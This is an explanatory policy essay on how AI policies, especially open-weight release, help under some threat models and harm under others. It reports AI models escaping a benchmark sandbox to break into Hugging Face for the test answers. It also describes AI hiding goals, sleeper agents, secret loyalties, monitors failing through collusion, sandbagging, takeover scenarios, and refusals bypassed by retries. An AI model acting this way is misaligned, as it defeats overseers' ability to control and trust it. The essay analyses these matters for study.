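# Which AI policies flip sign depending on the threat model you hold

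## What does it mean for an AI policy to flip sign, and why does it happen?

An AI policy flips sign when it is net beneficial under one threat model and net harmful under another. A threat model is an account of who or what causes an AI disaster, by what route and how fast. Governments and AI companies set policies on who may build the most capable AI systems, who may use them, how quickly they reach the public and how much outsiders may know about them. People who argue for one of these policies usually have a particular disaster in mind, but a policy that makes that disaster less likely can make a different one more likely.

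In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare a future in which AI remains a tool that people control with one in which superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may escape control. They warn that defences against the dangers of one future might worsen those of the other. Their main example is nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or by forbidding open weights, the release of a model's learned parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. If superintelligence is coming, nonproliferation may help to contain it, because governments can watch a handful of developers. If it is not coming, the same policy leaves the AI market in fewer hands and worsens the technology's ordinary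 dangers. Supporting open models, by contrast, helps society to cope with ordinary AI but risks releasing an uncontrollable one.

Boaz Barak, who works at both Harvard and OpenAI, makes the same observation in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He sorts interventions along an axis from control to distribution. People who fear terrorists or runaway AI have reason to favour control, which means restricting frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) to trusted users and keeping research secret. People who fear a small ruling group have reason to favour distribution, which means giving many people access to AI and making what laboratories and governments do with it more transparent. Barak expects neither extreme to end well, and prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

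### Size and direction

A short formula separates a sign flip from an ordinary disagreement:

EV(policy) = Σ (credence in a threat model) × (effect of the policy if that threat model is right)

EV is expected value, a credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and Σ is a sum over all threat models. An effect is positive if the policy reduces harm compared with not adopting it.

If a policy prevents 3 units of harm under threat model A and 1 unit under threat model B, someone convinced of A values it three times as highly as someone convinced of B, but both should vote for it. If it instead causes 1 unit of harm under B, they should vote differently. With a credence of c in A and 1 − c in B, the policy's expected value is then 3c − (1 − c), or 4c − 1, which is above zero only if c exceeds 25%. In general, a policy that does good of size a under A and harm of size b under B is worth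 having only if the credence in A exceeds b/(a + b). Stakes therefore matter as much as likelihood, and if the harm under B were 30 units, the policy would be worth having only with a credence in A above about 91%.

People who disagree only about how much good a policy does can compromise on a weaker version, and everyone gains something. When they disagree about whether it helps or harms, one side believes that even the weaker version does harm. This is roughly why Narayanan and Kapoor expect compromise to fail on nonproliferation. They describe the effects of AI policies as uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction", and they doubt that anyone can estimate the probabilities well enough to use a formula like the one above. Even without precise numbers, the formula is useful for showing which beliefs the case for a policy depends on.

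### Fast takeoff

Fast takeoff is the claim that once AI automates AI research, it will improve so quickly that people and institutions cannot keep up. The argument goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would design better machines, which would design better ones still. The best-known recent version is *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that follows an invented company, OpenBrain, almost month by month.

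The story measures how much AI speeds up research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, including the time that experiments take. OpenBrain's first research model has a multiplier of 1.5, which updates raise to 2, and its successor has a multiplier of 3. Each gain brings the next model sooner, and that model raises the multiplier again. This loop would end when research hit hard limits. If ordinary research would have hit them after five to ten more years, research at a hundred times the speed would hit them in roughly 18 to 37 days.

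Fast progress is dangerous in this scenario because developers cannot confirm that they control their models. They write down how a model should behave and train it to comply, but they cannot look inside it to check whether it has adopted those goals or only behaves well when tested. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, pushes developers to hand more and more research to these models anyway. *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), a summary by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, describes a bad ending in which misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. This outcome is called AI takeover. Alexander put the scenario at about the 80th percentile for speed, meaning that he and his co-authors thought at the time that slower progress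 was more likely.

Several things must be true for this to happen. The research loop must overcome both diminishing returns and any shortage of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The models must hold unintended goals for long periods and conceal them. The AI systems that developers use to monitor other AI systems must also fail, which Barak sees as the weak point in the scenario. He thinks current models misread their tasks or cheat at them without pursuing separate aims, and as long as that holds, a second model can catch the first. Adding more monitors would achieve nothing if the models colluded, which he doesn't rule out for more capable models.

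### Misuse

In the misuse model, criminals, terrorists or hostile states use AI to cause mass harm, chiefly by cyber or biological attack. The AI doesn't need goals of its own, because people supply the intent. The classic statement of this worry is a thought experiment in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. If it had taken only a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery, secrecy would have failed, since other physicists would have found the same method. A ban on glass or metal would have been close to unenforceable. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city, perhaps just out of curiosity.

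Bostrom traces the danger to three features of the world, which he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every individual or small group. They also have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. And human motives vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, a world in this condition is extremely likely to be devastated. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

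Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied this reasoning to biology in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In the passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) excerpts, he says the attackers who might gain most from AI are disturbed and unskilled individuals. He thinks an attack is unlikely at the moment it becomes widely possible. But he sees the risk adding up across millions of people and a few years into a serious risk of a major attack, which could cause millions of casualties.

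The argument works only if a lack of know-how is what holds attackers back. If they lack materials, or cannot gather them unnoticed, better advice from a chatbot changes little. Barak thinks biological weapons come closest to meeting this condition, because many people may already be able to get the equipment. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end. The danger may also be temporary. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability closes once protective technology becomes affordable, so restrictions on AI would give that technology time to arrive. But his general solution is far stronger global governance and preventive policing, up to real-time surveillance of everyone. Someone who mainly fears tyranny would see this as the very outcome to prevent.

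### Power concentration

Power concentration means that a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else, by a coup or by slower means. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the coup route. Its premise is that even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to administer and workers to produce, and all of these people can refuse. AI that does their work removes the need for their consent. The rest of the argument covers three risk factors.

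One is AI that is loyal only to institutional leaders. For example, an army might buy autonomous robots during an international crisis. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. Their designers also train them to follow the law, but never decide which takes priority if the two conflict. He later gives an illegal order, and in some circumstances the robots carry it out. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. Forethought points out that leaders hold legitimate authority, which makes it hard to specify in advance when a machine should refuse them, and that wars and emergencies cut short the scrutiny that might have caught the mistake.

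Secret loyalties are harder to see. An AI system may appear to serve an institution while it works for somebody else, as a human spy does. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is the head of a leading AI company who has replaced most of the research staff with AI. In its scenario, he tells these systems to give the next generation a hidden loyalty to him, each generation passes it on, and eventually the company's models run military equipment. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Auditors might detect a more sophisticated version, but they start at a disadvantage if the company has much better AI than they do.

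A few people with exclusive access to the strongest AI could use its superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design and strategy to seize control of military systems or secretly build their own, even if no one had put AI into the army beforehand. They might need only a small force, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces didn't intervene. Access can narrow to fewer companies as training costs rise, as automated research extends the leader's advantage, or as a government merges rival developers. It can also narrow within a company, where executives may reserve the most dangerous models for themselves while AI takes over the work of employees who used to have access.

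These factors reinforce one another. Obedient research systems make it easy to plant secret loyalties, exclusive access makes those loyalties hard for anyone else to find, and a secretly loyal system can deliberately perform badly for everyone except its master. All of this depends on AI surpassing top human experts in fields such as cyber offence and weapons development. Loyalties, whether overt or secret, matter most once armies and governments rely on AI. Solving the technical problem of control doesn't remove the threat, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey someone seizing power.

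Power could also become extremely concentrated by slower routes. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a company or country that grows richer than the rest of the world combined, and a public that understands events only through AI advisers built by the people who are gaining power. It also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research may prove weak, so that laggards catch up. Commercial competition may keep good models widely available. Voters, courts and the press may defend their own position. And people tempted to seize power may hold back for fear that their AI would turn on them.

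### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a disaster that nobody carries out, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. They first ask why these systems serve people as well as they do now. Part of the answer is that people deliberately steer them through votes, strikes and consumer choice. The larger part, they think, is that the systems cannot run without people, a dependence that is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

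In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Firms need people to make their products and to buy them. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and with them the spending power that made firms attend to their wants. States similarly depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a self-interested reason to educate the population and extend political rights.

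Oil states show what can happen when a government depends less on its citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states because their revenue comes from a resource instead of from taxes on citizens' work. People who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to drift the same way. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* raised Norway as a counterexample, since it was a rich democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. The commenter conceded that this is a single case, and that oil is a far smaller share of Norway's economy than AI might one day be of every country's. Norway does show that democracy can survive the loss of the tax link where its institutions are already strong. But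 Norway still needs people to staff its army, courts and ministries, and AI could end that need too.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one system tend to spread to the others, so we can't count on the state to repair the harm done by the market, or the reverse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping opinion. A government that pays everyone an income to make up for lost wages relieves the hardship but moves the problem from the economy to politics, because citizens now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for its revenue.

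For people to be completely disempowered, AI must become a better substitute for them in nearly every role, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move to others. Firms and countries that hold back must also lose out to competitors, and people who see what is happening must fail to act together in time. The process could be slow. It could also happen with every AI system doing exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues consider methods for aligning individual systems insufficient.

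### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the main rival to all four threat models, the view that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and stay under human control, so that ordinary social harms matter most. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building applications and from adopting them, and they think most benefits and risks come from adoption. Adoption is slow for reasons that more capable models do not remove. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their plants around the production line. A tool for predicting sepsis from the software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

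If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a step in each threat model fails. A sudden advance in AI methods does not bring an equally sudden increase in power over the world. An AI that misreads its instructions fails at low-stakes work before anyone trusts it with more. Attackers still have to get dangerous materials past screening. People keep working, increasingly at supervising AI. The remaining risks are familiar harms from past technologies, including inequality, lost jobs, surveillance, a weakened press and concentrated power, which the two authors call extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Their view can therefore reverse a policy's sign without adding a new catastrophe, because a measure against superintelligence loses its benefit but keeps its drawbacks.

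Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It wrote that the main disagreement is whether AI enters a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, with results that make arguments from today's limits irrelevant. It also disputed the examples, arguing that hospitals buying prediction software are among the most cautious adopters, while the pace depends on the most aggressive ones. Its case rests chiefly on three of those: AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research at once, whatever hospitals do. So the two sides could agree about the sepsis tool and still disagree about takeoff. Settling that disagreement requires evidence on self-improvement, which is separate from the evidence on adoption.

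### How the threat models overlap

The four threat models overlap. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* arranges the outcomes on a grid with two axes, both matters of degree: whether AI or humans hold the power, and whether someone sought it or it built up without a plan. AI takeover is the deliberate rise of AI, and a coup is the deliberate rise of a few humans. Gradual disempowerment is mostly unplanned, and so is the case where wealth from AI builds up in a few hands. The post also notes that disempowerment need not concentrate power, since power could end up spread across many non-human actors.

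A fast takeoff also makes a power grab easier, because the same loop that might produce uncontrollable AI would give the first company to start it a lead over everyone else. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought argues that once progress accelerates, a delay of that length could mean an enormous gap in capability. In Alexander's summary, if the makers of superintelligence fail to align it, it may turn on humanity, and if they succeed, power by default falls to a few dozen or so technology magnates and officials. Work on alignment alone would therefore replace the first outcome with the second.

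Because of this overlap, credences in the threat models can add up to more than 100%. A person might give 40% to fast takeoff and 70% to power concentration, counting some futures under both. The formula still works as long as you count each harm only once. The simplest way to do this is to count a coup during a fast takeoff under power concentration, and AI takeover under fast takeoff.

### The levers

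Policies affect these dangers by changing a few things, and the threat models conflict most over one of them, the number of actors who hold powerful AI. 80,000 Hours gives arguments for and against having a single developer. A sole developer has no rival pressing it to skimp on safety, which lowers the risk of takeover, and terrorists can't get access to dangerous capabilities if only one actor holds them. But nobody can keep that developer in check, and the struggle to become the sole developer might itself be dangerous, since everyone would know how much was at stake.

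Policies can also change how fast AI improves. Slower progress gives researchers time to test models and rivals time to catch up with a leader. But defenders wait longer for better tools, and Barak worries that a pause could entrench the companies already in front. Other policies change who can see what is happening. Secrecy keeps model weights and methods from thieves and hostile states, but it also hides what insiders do. 80,000 Hours warns that the more development happens in secret, the harder it is for outsiders to oppose a further concentration of power.

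The last lever is how much institutions still need people. Rules that keep humans in the army, the civil service and the courts mean that people can still refuse to cooperate, which protects against both a coup and slow disempowerment. But Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence or administration to be outcompeted by countries that do not.

These levers can flip a policy's sign in two ways. First, the same lever may need to move in opposite directions under two threat models, as the number of actors does under misuse and power concentration. Second, one policy may move several levers at once. For example, a government that moves all frontier development into a single secure facility makes theft harder, but it also reduces the number of developers and shuts out most of the people who might notice a secret loyalty. Someone who judges the plan only by its effect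 on theft will get its sign wrong if the other two effects are larger.

### An invented example

Made-up numbers show how a small change in belief can reverse a policy. Suppose that n actors have access to a powerful model, and that each of them, independently, has a probability q of using it for a catastrophic attack. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose also that a power grab becomes less likely the more actors can check one another, with a probability of 0.1/n. The total risk is then

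1 − (1 − q)ⁿ + 0.1/n

(The sum slightly overstates the chance of at least one disaster, because both could happen.) The policy widens access from 10 actors to 100.

| Chance q that each actor misuses the model | Total risk with 10 actors | Total risk with 100 actors | Number of actors with the lowest total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 9.6% | about 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.1% | about 32 |
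| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.2% | about 100 |

If q is 1 in 1,000, widening access from 10 to 100 actors raises the total risk almost fivefold. If q is 1 in 100,000, the same policy cuts the risk to about a fifth. The power-grab term falls from 1% to 0.1% in both cases, so the reversal comes entirely from the misuse term, which grows roughly in proportion to n × q. The increase in misuse risk is much larger than the fall in power-grab risk in the first case and much smaller in the second. The effect reverses near q = 1 in 10,000, where the total risk is about the same with 10 actors as with 100, and lower at some number in between. When the risks are small, the safest number of actors is approximately the square root of 0.1/q, so even among people who agree about q, whether they should favor wider access depends on how many actors already have it.

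Suppose a government does not know q and thinks only the top and bottom rows of the table are possible. Widening access adds about 7.6 percentage points of risk in the top row and removes about 0.8 in the bottom row. By the rule b/(a + b), widening access raises expected risk if the top row has more than roughly a 10% chance of being correct. On these numbers, a government that is 85% sure that misuse is very rare should still refuse to widen access, because the top row has the remaining 15%.

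The refusal depends on treating the two disasters as equally bad. If a lasting dictatorship is ten times worse than an attack, the turning point for q rises to about 1 in 1,000, and widening access looks good over a much larger range of beliefs. The formula also leaves out defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people with access to strong AI find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use them. If so, q would fall as n rises. If it fell fast enough, wider access would reduce both risks and the sign would no longer flip.

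## Is it safer to release model weights openly?

In the invented example, a government widened access from 10 actors to 100. Publishing a model's weights widens access to everyone with suitable hardware, and nobody can reverse it. Release tends to do good under the power-concentration threat model because it makes it harder for a small group to keep the best AI for itself. It tends to do harm where one attacker could cause enormous damage before anyone can respond, as with an engineered virus. Whether release helps or harms is less clear for cyberattacks, AI takeover and gradual disempowerment, and depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones.

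### What release changes

A company that offers a closed model runs it on its own servers and receives every request. It can screen requests with classifiers (smaller models that flag dangerous requests), ban a user, fix a safeguard that someone has broken, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights.

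The remaining safeguard is the model's own training. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Often this isn't even necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times. The nonprofit SaferAI gave offensive-cyber and biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, has more safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's guarded models. Anthropic, which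 published these results, competes with Z.ai. But AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

Licence terms do not reliably prevent misuse of open models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite reports that Meta's open models were put to Chinese military use even though the licence forbade it. They also note that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

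The benefits come from the same loss of control. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and rely on a version that no supplier can alter or discontinue. Outside researchers can study the model's internals, which some of AISI's safety research requires.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and promised to publish its weights at the end of the month. Analysts said it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, both to prevent a crippling cyberattack and to protect the American lead (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Fortune). On 24 July Nvidia's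 chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restrictions.

Counts of the signatories to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) differ because the list kept growing. NVIDIA's copy, the original, has 25, among them Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Microsoft's copy has the same text and date but a longer list, which includes OpenAI, Google and Amazon. It also has a note that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

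The signatories concede that a developer can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still oppose a ban. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They also argue that many outside researchers can find flaws in an open model, while a closed one may fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

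Dario Amodei replied on the website of Anthropic, which had not signed. He opposes a ban too, because it would bind legitimate American businesses, which are not the ones likely to misuse a model. He most fears that an authoritarian state will build the strongest AI and use it for military superiority or repression, which it could do while keeping the weights secret. He wants chip export controls, action against companies that train models on the outputs of American ones at industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

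Amodei disputes the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he argues, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants tests to settle such questions before release.

Forlini doubts every side's motives. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Replit builds products on other companies' models and wants them cheap, and OpenAI doesn't want the government to decide which models companies may offer. Anthropic has an interest too, since free models compete with the ones it sells. These interests explain how two camps that both reject a ban could still disagree strongly, but they don't settle who is right about attackers and defenders. A mandatory test matters only if a model can fail it, and failing would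 amount to a ban on releasing that model.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The argument that open weights help defenders is strongest in cybersecurity, where the skill that finds a hole for an intruder also finds it for the owner. A break-in that July at Hugging Face, which runs the main repository for open models, gave the signatories a good example. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Staff wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened. They first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which let them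 do in hours what would usually take days and kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intrusion came from its own models. It had been testing several, including an unreleased prototype, on a hacking benchmark with their usual refusals reduced. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment's software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's answers.

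In the incident, an open model helped a defender when closed ones were unavailable. However, a provider could make closed models available to defenders without publishing any weights, and OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. The incident shows that keeping weights private does not keep a model contained, but OpenAI could afterwards deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and restrict access to it, which nobody could have done if its weights had been published.

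Open models also help attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, the model turned these fixes into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore use a published fix to find the vulnerability it corrects, so finding vulnerabilities faster protects people only if they receive the updates quickly.

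Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models, argued early in the autumn that GLM-5.3 was about as dangerous as Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic restricted to selected defenders in April. Since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release, he concluded that the world would have been more or less fine with an open Mythos. In October, a run of critical software vulnerabilities came to light. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by the argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry maintains software. One quiet month was weak evidence, because attackers need time to organise, but nothing Lambert describes by the end of October was a catastrophe.

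Biology is different because society has no equivalent of a software update. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that information about bioweapons is already online, and that whatever works against bioterrorism today, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against attackers who use AI. Amodei's example assumes that widely available materials would be enough for an attack. If he is right, their defence fails. If he is wrong, an open model adds much less danger than he fears. Under the misuse model, whether open release is safer therefore depends heavily on whether an attacker would need materials that can be restricted.

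### How far behind are open models?

If companies keep their best models closed, defenders with access get a head start before similar abilities become freely available to everyone. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with this kind of access used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The head start lasts until open models catch up with closed ones, and several groups have measured how long that takes.

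AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. It gave GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks ranging from near-beginner to expert level. The closed models that did about equally well, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, were four months older. AISI also had GLM-5.2 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI treats this second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also lack the active defenders that an intruder would meet in a well-protected company. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government body CAISI, also matched the model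 to Opus 4.6 on hacking.

The research group Epoch AI combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can construct an attack. On 16 October, Lee and Barry (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model on this index, scored where closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. The model and the tests were both different from those in July, so this result doesn't mean that the gap had grown since then.

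For general ability, the lag looks shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it using an index from the company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The result depends on the date of measurement, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

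All these figures compare open models with closed models that are already public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six on public ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. AISI, however, probably underrated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

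At the current pace, a lag of a few months between open and closed models makes a large difference in capability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can.

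### Why the lag affects the sign

If defenders need r months to close a weakness once the best closed models can exploit it, and open models lag by l months, attackers who depend on open models have r − l months to use it, or none if r is smaller than l. With a lag of four to seven months, a company that can patch its software in three months is safe from these attackers. If a defence against a new virus takes two years, the same lag leaves 17 to 20 months of exposure, though AISI measured only hacking and the lag in biology could be different. A lag of months can therefore make open release tolerable for much of cybersecurity without making it tolerable for biology. The head start also helps only defenders whom the closed providers will serve, which in July did not include Hugging Face.

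For AI takeover and power concentration, the important gap between leading and open developers is in capability, and a lag in months is a poor measure of it during a fast takeoff. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed, unless open developers had sped up as well. This should somewhat reassure someone who fears takeover, since the open models that anyone can run unmonitored would be far weaker than the closed models available to guard against them. It should alarm someone who fears a power grab, since a public with technology five years behind could do little to check the leading company. Open weights do most to spread power when progress is slow and least in a fast takeoff, when a power grab would be easiest.

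### Alexander's argument for waiting

Scott Alexander has made the most developed case for leaving open models alone from inside the community that worries about AI takeover. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he expects that open weights probably won't last in the long term but opposes spending effort on a ban now. His argument has four premises:

1. **Takeover.** Closed models lead open ones by about six months and will probably go on doing so. If the closed models are aligned, they can warn people about dangerous open models and help to prepare for them.
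2. **Warning.** People who misuse open models will do limited damage before they can do catastrophic damage, and governments react strongly to limited damage.
3. **Independence.** Open weights are the only way for users to own an AI outright, and without them it is harder to avoid depending on a few companies.
4. **Political cost.** Supporters of open weights are numerous and sincere, so campaigning against them would use up influence that is needed against AI takeover, where a clever adversary would give no warning.

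The takeover premise depends on the closed models being aligned, and Alexander says nobody yet knows how to align them. He concludes that open developers cannot ruin a safe situation, because none exists. This seems hasty, since a company can at least switch off a closed model that misbehaves, as OpenAI did with its prototype. His better point is that users of an open model can run it but lack the compute to improve on it. In 2016 he objected to OpenAI's plan to be open because he thought anyone with the algorithms could become a rival laboratory, and the cost of training has made that much harder. Open release probably slightly raises the risk of takeover while closed models lead. It would raise the risk far more if an open model could do frontier research on modest hardware.

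The argument depends mostly on the premise that there will be a warning. Alexander says that the typical bioterrorist attack kills nobody, and that AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. In his scenario, an attack that would have killed one person kills two, and the government panics and bans everything. He considers the best objection to be that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no attack between those two points. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should alarm governments enough to act.

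We can test this with invented numbers. Going from twofold to thousandfold takes about nine doublings. If attacks occur at random at a rate of λ a year and the interval lasts T years, the chance of no warning attack is e^(−λT). The last column assumes that a ban takes effect a year after the warning.

| AI's help to attackers doubles every | Time from twofold to thousandfold | Chance of no warning at one attack a year | Chance of no warning at one attack a decade | Growth in that help before the ban |
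|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.75 years | 2% | 69% | about 5 times |
| 2 months | 1.5 years | 22% | 86% | 64 times |
| 1 month | 9 months | 47% | 93% | about 4,000 times |

If doubling is slow and there is an attack every year, Alexander is right, and a warning is almost certain. He is probably wrong if there is only one attack a decade, even at the slowest doubling rate. His argument therefore depends on his reply about frequency, which he offers as a judgement without data.

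The last column shows a problem he doesn't discuss. A ban stops new releases, but everyone keeps the models they already downloaded, so a warning helps only if the government acts on it before anyone publishes a model capable of catastrophe. If the help that models give doubles every five months, a year's delay takes it from twofold to about tenfold, still well below a catastrophic level. If it doubles every month, it passes a thousandfold in the same year. Anyone who thinks a fast takeoff is likely should therefore trust warnings less, even when the danger is misuse. Chinese laboratories could also keep publishing models unless China adopted the ban.

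Alexander's prediction that hacking will alarm governments into panic and prohibition has been partly tested. Lambert's account of October describes a large effort to find and patch vulnerabilities, with the security firms that respond to attacks under strain. That response is sensible and well short of what Alexander predicted. Governments may also blame the wrong kind of model. When Hugging Face first disclosed its break-in, it could not tell whether the attacker had used an open or a closed model, and it later emerged that the model was closed.

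The independence premise has some recent support. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market over security concerns. Nobody can take away a downloaded model in this way. But the weights are of little use without a machine to run them. Even heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most people would have to rent servers from a company that could cut them off. Smaller models are more practical for individuals, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier models within a year of their release.

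Independence also matters for power concentration, because exclusive access was one of Forethought's three risk factors for a coup. Open weights give courts, journalists and rival politicians a capable model that the leading company does not control, and researchers can examine it for secret loyalties, though they may miss them. But a general who wants an AI that obeys illegal orders could take an open model and train away its refusals, and no provider could stop him. On balance, releasing weights still helps under this threat model, provided the open models are close enough to the frontier to be useful.

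### Can anyone enforce nonproliferation?

Even if open release did more harm than good, restricting it would help only if the restriction worked, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would not. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, so the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. The cost of training is insignificant to a state or a rich company and keeps falling for everyone else. Criminals can ignore licences. As training needs less hardware, governments would have to monitor more computers and would need increasingly draconian powers to do so. In June 2026, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* described the intelligence-sharing countries of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as believing that they could no longer confine offensive cyber abilities to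 benign users.

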